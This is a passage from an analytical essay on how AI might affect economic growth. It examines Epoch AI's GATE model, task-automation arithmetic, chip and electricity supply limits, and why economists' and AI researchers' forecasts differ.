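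How far this would go depends on customers as well as technology. If machine-made goods were free, families would have more money to spend on a human teacher, but as her wages rose, a robot kindergarten would look cheaper every year. If enough parents accepted the robot, the elasticity would be above 1 and workers' share of income would fall. Nobody has measured how large this protected part of the economy is. Jones and Tonetti chose the 3 per cent in their simulations as an illustration.

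New products could also change what people want. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell imagined an economy that produced only horses. Its people would be better off with five horses than one, but even an unlimited number would leave them worse off than a middle-class American today. Similarly, more copies of existing goods have limited value, and people might prefer to spend the extra income on human company. But Trammell also expects that AI could invent things people want very much, which could draw spending away from human services.

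### Whether robots and AI research can remove the limits

The usual reply is that AI can help remove these limits. Robots could take over physical work, and AI could design better robots, find new sources of energy and automate whatever still held production back. Trammell points out that discovering a new bottleneck can raise or lower a growth forecast. Growth may be slower than expected because the economy runs into the bottleneck, or faster if the bottleneck has been slowing growth all along and AI can relieve it more quickly than people did.

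His example is research. People work together slowly because each understands only part of a large project. The internet made collaboration easier, and a single large AI system that kept track of the whole project could make it easier still. But research has limits that more computation can't remove. A company can send any number of engineers to improve an assembly line, but they can make only so much progress in five minutes. An AI model might design a thousand robot hands in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build and test them.

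For the reply to hold, machines would have to take over people's remaining tasks much faster than they have in the past. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income stays steady, output per person grows each year by about 0.5 per cent plus 1.43 times the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over. Growth of 30 per cent, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, would require machines to take over about a fifth of people's remaining tasks every year, compared with 1.7 per cent historically.

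AI may be able to take over a fifth of the remaining computer work each year. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that the best agent couldn't complete fell by 14 per cent in under eight months, a rate of more than a fifth a year. But these were test projects, and none involved physical work. There is no sign yet of robots taking over physical tasks nearly that fast.

The economy would also need to build the robots and supply their energy quickly, and customers would have to accept machines for nearly everything. If a small share of work still required humans, output could make a large one-off rise, but growth would eventually stop accelerating if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

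*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects growth, also relies on the fraction of tasks that machines do. Trammell finds this kind of model less useful than he used to. One problem with counting tasks is that they aren't equally important. A machine could take over 19 of the 20 steps in a job and save very little time if most of the hours go into the remaining step.

If the limits are removed one after another, most of the gain comes at the end. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and equally important tasks, making half of the tasks free doubles output if workers stay in their present jobs. Making 90 per cent free raises output tenfold, and making 99 per cent free raises it a hundredfold. Growth could therefore stay modest for years after AI had taken over most office work, then rise sharply as robots took over the last physical tasks.

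## Growth forecasts that take computing as their input

How soon machines can take over the remaining tasks depends partly on how much computing power they have. In March 2025, Epoch AI released *GATE*, which it calls the most complete macroeconomic model of AI's effects that it knows of. One module turns investment into computing power. Another determines which tasks that computing power can automate and how many workers it can replace, and a third calculates world output. Part of that output then pays for more chips and research, which let machines automate more tasks.

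In the model, a single imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on AI software, and other capital such as buildings and machines. The planner chooses the mix that makes households' consumption most valuable over the long run.

### From investment to digital workers

*GATE* measures computing power in effective FLOP, which count better software as if it were extra chips. If new software lets the accounts office's model enter twice as many invoices with the same operations, each FLOP counts as two. Better software helps every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only the chips bought from then on. Research improves both by the same rule:

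*growth of efficiency = θ × research spending^λ / efficiency^φ*

θ sets the initial pace. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 per cent, and φ slows progress as the easy improvements run out. Chips start out improving by 27.5 per cent a year and software by 70 per cent.

Epoch AI also assumes that 30 per cent of chips fail or become obsolete each year, and that chips cost more the faster the stock expands. By the paper's formula, adding a tenth to the world's chips within a year costs about a third more than their normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. These multiples look too high, since the real stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 without any such jump in prices. The starting stock is also too small. The paper assumes 10^28 FLOP a year for running models, the output of about 320,000 H100s,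 but chipmakers had sold 6.7 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Even if only half of those were running models, the real figure was about ten times the paper's.

AI can do 10 per cent of tasks until the largest training run passes about 3 × 10^30 effective FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that automates another 15 per cent of tasks, so AI can do all tasks once the largest run reaches 3 × 10^36 effective FLOP.

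An AI model can also do some tasks beyond its training by using more computation each time. If settling disputed invoices called for a training run ten times as large as any so far, today's model could still settle them under the default assumptions, but it would use 100 times as much computation per dispute as the larger model. This works for tasks that need up to about 300 times as much training, so a run of about 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the size of Grok 4's, would be enough to automate the first new tasks.

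The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computation the planner assigns to it divided by the computation needed to replace one worker. For the easiest task, replacing one worker takes only 10^15 FLOP a year. This figure is based on early programs for recognising written characters, which needed about a million operations per character. Reading 20 characters a second all year would take roughly 6 × 10^14 operations, which Epoch AI rounds up to 10^15.

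### Where the brain comes in

*GATE* bases the computing requirement for its hardest task on Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. Epoch AI raises this to 10^24 operations a year because it considers brains very efficient. At that level, replacing one worker on the hardest task takes 32 H100s running all year. The requirement rises exponentially from the easiest task to the hardest, so a few hard tasks account for most of the computation.

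Epoch AI considers 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP a year plausible for the hardest task. The table shows how many chips it would take to match the model's 3.6 billion workers if those workers were spread evenly across tasks. It assumes that AI can do every task, that software stops improving, and that the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

| FLOP a year to replace a worker on the hardest task | H100s per worker, average task | H100-equivalents to match all workers | Date reached |
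|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.02 | 70 million | mid-2027 |
| 10^24 (default) | 1.5 | 5.5 billion | early 2032 |
| 10^26 | 125 | 450 billion | late 2036 |

The choice changes the date by almost ten years. If software doubled every chip's effective power each year, the difference would shrink to between five and six years.

The brain also influences the model's figure for the training computation needed for full automation, 3 × 10^36 FLOP. This figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as guides to how much computation it might take to create a very capable AI. Epoch AI gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

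The amount of computation assumed for the hardest task matters much less early in the transition. For a task 30 per cent of the way up the difficulty scale, replacing a worker takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP a year once AI has been trained enough to do the task. One H100 could then replace about 63,000 workers, or 16,000 if the hardest task needed 100 times the default amount of computation. In either case, digital workers for the easier tasks would cost almost nothing.

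That seems far too generous. At Milkweed's exchange rate, which comes from software tasks, an H100 running all week replaces about eight people working 40 hours each. If the easier tasks needed as much computing per worker, replacing 30 per cent of the world's workers would take about 130 million H100-equivalents, four times the mid-2026 stock. A chip shortage could therefore hold back growth at a stage when it has little effect in GATE.

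### The default forecast

With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider this "extremely unlikely", although both worked on the model. According to the notes for *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of a podcast on the economics of AI, the hosts were "practically falling out of [their] chairs" at the number. Epoch AI says that the results depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also warns that the program that searches for the planner's best choices can make mistakes, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

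The relationship between automation and growth is more informative than the dates. Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They had expected the tasks still done by people to limit growth more.

The production formula is part of the reason they don't. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones. If AI does the automated tasks in unlimited quantity, raising the share of tasks that are automated from 10 to 30 per cent increases output by about 50 per cent, even without new buildings or machines. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, output still rises by about 26 per cent.

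The speed of automation affects growth more than the elasticity does. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent of people's remaining tasks a year, raising the share of tasks automated from 10 to 30 per cent would take about 15 years, and a 50 per cent gain in output over that period would add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. GATE reaches 20 per cent growth because its planner pays for the necessary training runs within a few years.

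The planner can afford this because it spends about 25 trillion dollars on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Workers earn about half of all income, so automating their work a little sooner is hugely valuable in the model. Actual spending on AI data centres was about 600 billion dollars in 2026, or half a per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho don't know which of many possible reasons explains the difference, but they take it as some evidence that the world invests too little. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, because investors who expected such high returns would be trying to buy every chip factory they could.

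Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the forecasts more cautious. One makes research less rewarding by assuming that companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another assumes investors see a 50 per cent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. The third stops workers from changing tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the best years of East Asia's economic boom, and becomes explosive around full automation. The first two additions together lower initial AI investment from 24 to 15 per cent of world output, which is still about 30 times the actual share.

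### Criticism from both sides

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review the model. He praised its treatment of chips and software and recommended publishing it, but doubted that one fixed elasticity could describe how people and AI work together. An AI that does routine work today makes experienced staff more valuable, but a better one might replace or supervise them. In the accounts office, an AI that enters invoices gives the accountant more to approve, while a later one might approve them itself. Golub thought that letting the elasticity change could significantly alter the predictions.

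He also found the trade-off between training and inference unclear. In the model, a larger training run makes difficult tasks cheaper to perform, yet the largest AI models usually cost the most per token. Both can be true if a large model needs far fewer tokens, but Golub wanted Epoch AI to explain this. He questioned whether the world does too little AI research, since companies ignore both the benefits and the risks their research creates for others.

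*GATE*'s most serious omission is robots, because it assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, including physical ones. It also leaves out the supply of training data and any new kinds of work people might take up. All of these omissions make the growth it forecasts too fast or too easy to achieve.

Other omissions make the model underestimate growth. It has no technological progress outside AI, so AI never helps to invent a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model was far too conservative because AI systems might improve their own software very quickly without more chips. The errors in each direction could be of very different sizes, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the forecast is about right.

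### Research done by chips

Restrepo includes the effect on technology that GATE leaves out. He assumes that

*growth of productivity = research effort / productivity^β*

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When people do the research, productivity can keep growing only as long as the number of researchers does. If AI can do all of it, research effort grows with computing capacity, and in the long run

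*growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)*

The 1 comes from chips that produce goods and services, and the 1/β comes from chips that do research, which makes all the other chips more productive. If every chip did research, growth would be only 1/β times the growth of computing.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for 1/β, from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, if human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity should grow by about 1.3 per cent a year, close to the actual American rate. If research were automated, doubling the world's computing capacity would raise output 2.5-fold instead of twofold. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, output would eventually grow 3.4-fold a year.

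Productivity growth would take time to rise. If it were 1.3 per cent a year when research effort started to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over three years to reach half its long-run rate, according to Restrepo's equation.

Restrepo also calculates what share of its computing a society should give to research. The long-run share is about 16 per cent if 1/β is 0.32 and if we use Epoch AI's values for people's patience and for how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. The share should be higher at first if technology has fallen behind what the new research capacity could achieve.

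Growth could accelerate further if the extra output funded ever faster growth in the number of chips. This happens for a time in GATE but not in Restrepo's model.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4 per cent for human researchers. Their figure combines 2.5-fold growth each year in the computing available for inference with a tenfold gain in the work each unit of computing can do. If AI started out doing a thousandth as much research as people, it would overtake them in a little over two years. With growth in computing alone, it would take seven and a half years.

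Most of the speed therefore comes from the tenfold gain in efficiency, which researchers would get in full only if they kept using models no more capable than last year's. The comparison also treats AI and human effort as interchangeable. An AI model that can search the literature but can't choose a worthwhile experiment may add little, no matter how many copies run.

### Whether chips will keep multiplying

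All these forecasts depend on the number of chips continuing to grow. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will, because chips may stop getting much cheaper. For ordinary microprocessors, performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, 29 per cent between 2004 and 2008, and only 8 per cent between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but the smallest features on chips are now approaching the size of atoms.

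These figures are old and leave out AI chips. The discussants also estimate that hardware efficiency for training language models rose 45-fold between 2014 and 2023, or about 53 per cent a year, so the slowdown in ordinary processors had not yet affected AI. Better algorithms contributed a further 22,000-fold improvement, or about threefold a year. But the largest part of the improvement in AI came from spending more on computing, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

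If the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 30 per cent a year, close to GATE's starting rate, spending has to rise by about 90 per cent a year for the capacity sold to keep growing 2.5-fold annually. Spending would go from 600 billion dollars in 2026 to 8 trillion in 2030 and 16 trillion in 2031, the last equal to 13 per cent of today's world output. Investors would pay that much only if AI were already earning a large part of what workers now earn. If AI raised output quickly, there would also be more money to invest.

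Electricity becomes a problem at about the same time. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and each H100-equivalent needs 20 per cent less power every year, as Dean expected, demand for power doubles annually. It would rise from 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 480 in 2030, about a seventh of the world's electricity. Memory could also become scarce, although so far capacity for long tasks has grown faster than peak speed. The heat limit in *GATE*, which caps chips at 1 per cent of the Earth's energy budget, is 200 million times the capacity of mid-2026, too high to matter in the near future.

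If these limits slowed chip growth to 40 per cent a year, spending would have to rise by only 8 per cent a year and power use by about 12 per cent. By the growth formula used earlier, this would cut what chips add to total work by almost three-quarters:

| | Chips grow 150% a year | Chips grow 40% a year | 40%, and computation per task halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to annual growth at a 0.2% chip share | 0.3 points | 0.08 points | 0.36 points |
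| At a 2% share | 3 points | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| At a 20% share | 30 points | 8 points | 36 points |
| Time for the share to rise from 2% to 20% | 2.7 years | 7.4 years | 2.4 years |

The last column shows that better software could make up for the whole slowdown. Even if the stock of chips grew by only 40 per cent a year, software that halved the computation per task each year would increase the work done by chips 2.8-fold a year. A slowdown in both chips and software would be much harder to overcome. Thompson and colleagues point out that the stock of chips might then level off, because nobody has a reason to buy more chips if using AI for the next task costs more than paying a person.

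### Why forecasters disagree

Most forecasts by economists are that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most by people who work in AI range from 3 to 30 points. An OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points and a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29 are typical of the economists' forecasts. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2 per cent in total over ten years.

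Low forecasts usually start from the tasks that current or slightly better AI can do. If AI can help with a fifth of all tasks, a quarter of those are worth automating, and automation cuts their cost by 15 per cent, the total saving is 0.75 per cent. The calculation is sound, but it leaves out anything that AI learns to do later. High forecasts assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything.

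GATE's production formula gives growth in either range, depending on how many tasks AI takes over. The figures below assume an elasticity of 0.6, enough chips to do the automated tasks, and no new buildings or machines.

| Further tasks AI takes over in ten years | Output after ten years | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all tasks | 10% higher | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 51% higher | 4.2 points |
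| 50% | 3.8 times as high | 14 points |

An economist who expects 5 per cent and an AI researcher who expects 50 per cent could agree on the formula and still give very different forecasts. They disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and counting chips can't resolve that.

The chip share limits how soon the higher forecasts could come true. Suppose AI learned to do half of all knowledge work. Doing that half at today's volume would take about 60 million H100-equivalents for inference at Milkweed's exchange rate, and 360 million at the least favourable rate. About 11.5 million were doing inference in mid-2026. If that number grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be enough chips in about two to four years. At 40 per cent a year, it would take five to ten. Economic growth of 14 per cent in 2027 would therefore require more than a software breakthrough, unless the breakthrough also cut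 the computation per task. By the early 2030s, the limit would rule out very few of the forecasts.

### Signs that the shift has begun

The earliest sign of a lasting boom in chips should be the construction of new factories, which has to begin about two years ahead. According to a study cited in *GATE*, a chip factory takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years to start production after building begins. The next sign to check is spending on AI data centres. If it keeps rising by 90 per cent a year, it will grow from 0.5 per cent of world output in 2026 to almost 2 per cent in 2028.

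Having more chips doesn't necessarily mean that AI is doing more work, so revenue from AI services matters too. In early 2026 it was about 0.15 per cent of workers' pay. If AI services cost a tenth of what people charge for the same work, revenue equal to 1 per cent of workers' pay would mean that chips do about 9 per cent of all work. At that share, chips would add about 14 percentage points a year to the growth of total work if they multiplied 2.5-fold each year, and between 3 and 4 points if they grew by 40 per cent a year. Revenue also has to be adjusted for falling prices.

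The share of income going to computers has fallen in American private business since the late 1990s. Tracking this share would help to show whether work that AI doesn't do is limiting AI's effect on growth. A lasting rise would suggest that computers were taking over new tasks faster than their old tasks were losing value.

Productivity statistics would probably be the last to change. If chips do 2 per cent of the work and the amount they do grows by 40 per cent a year, they add at most 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. It could take several years of data to distinguish that from normal variation.
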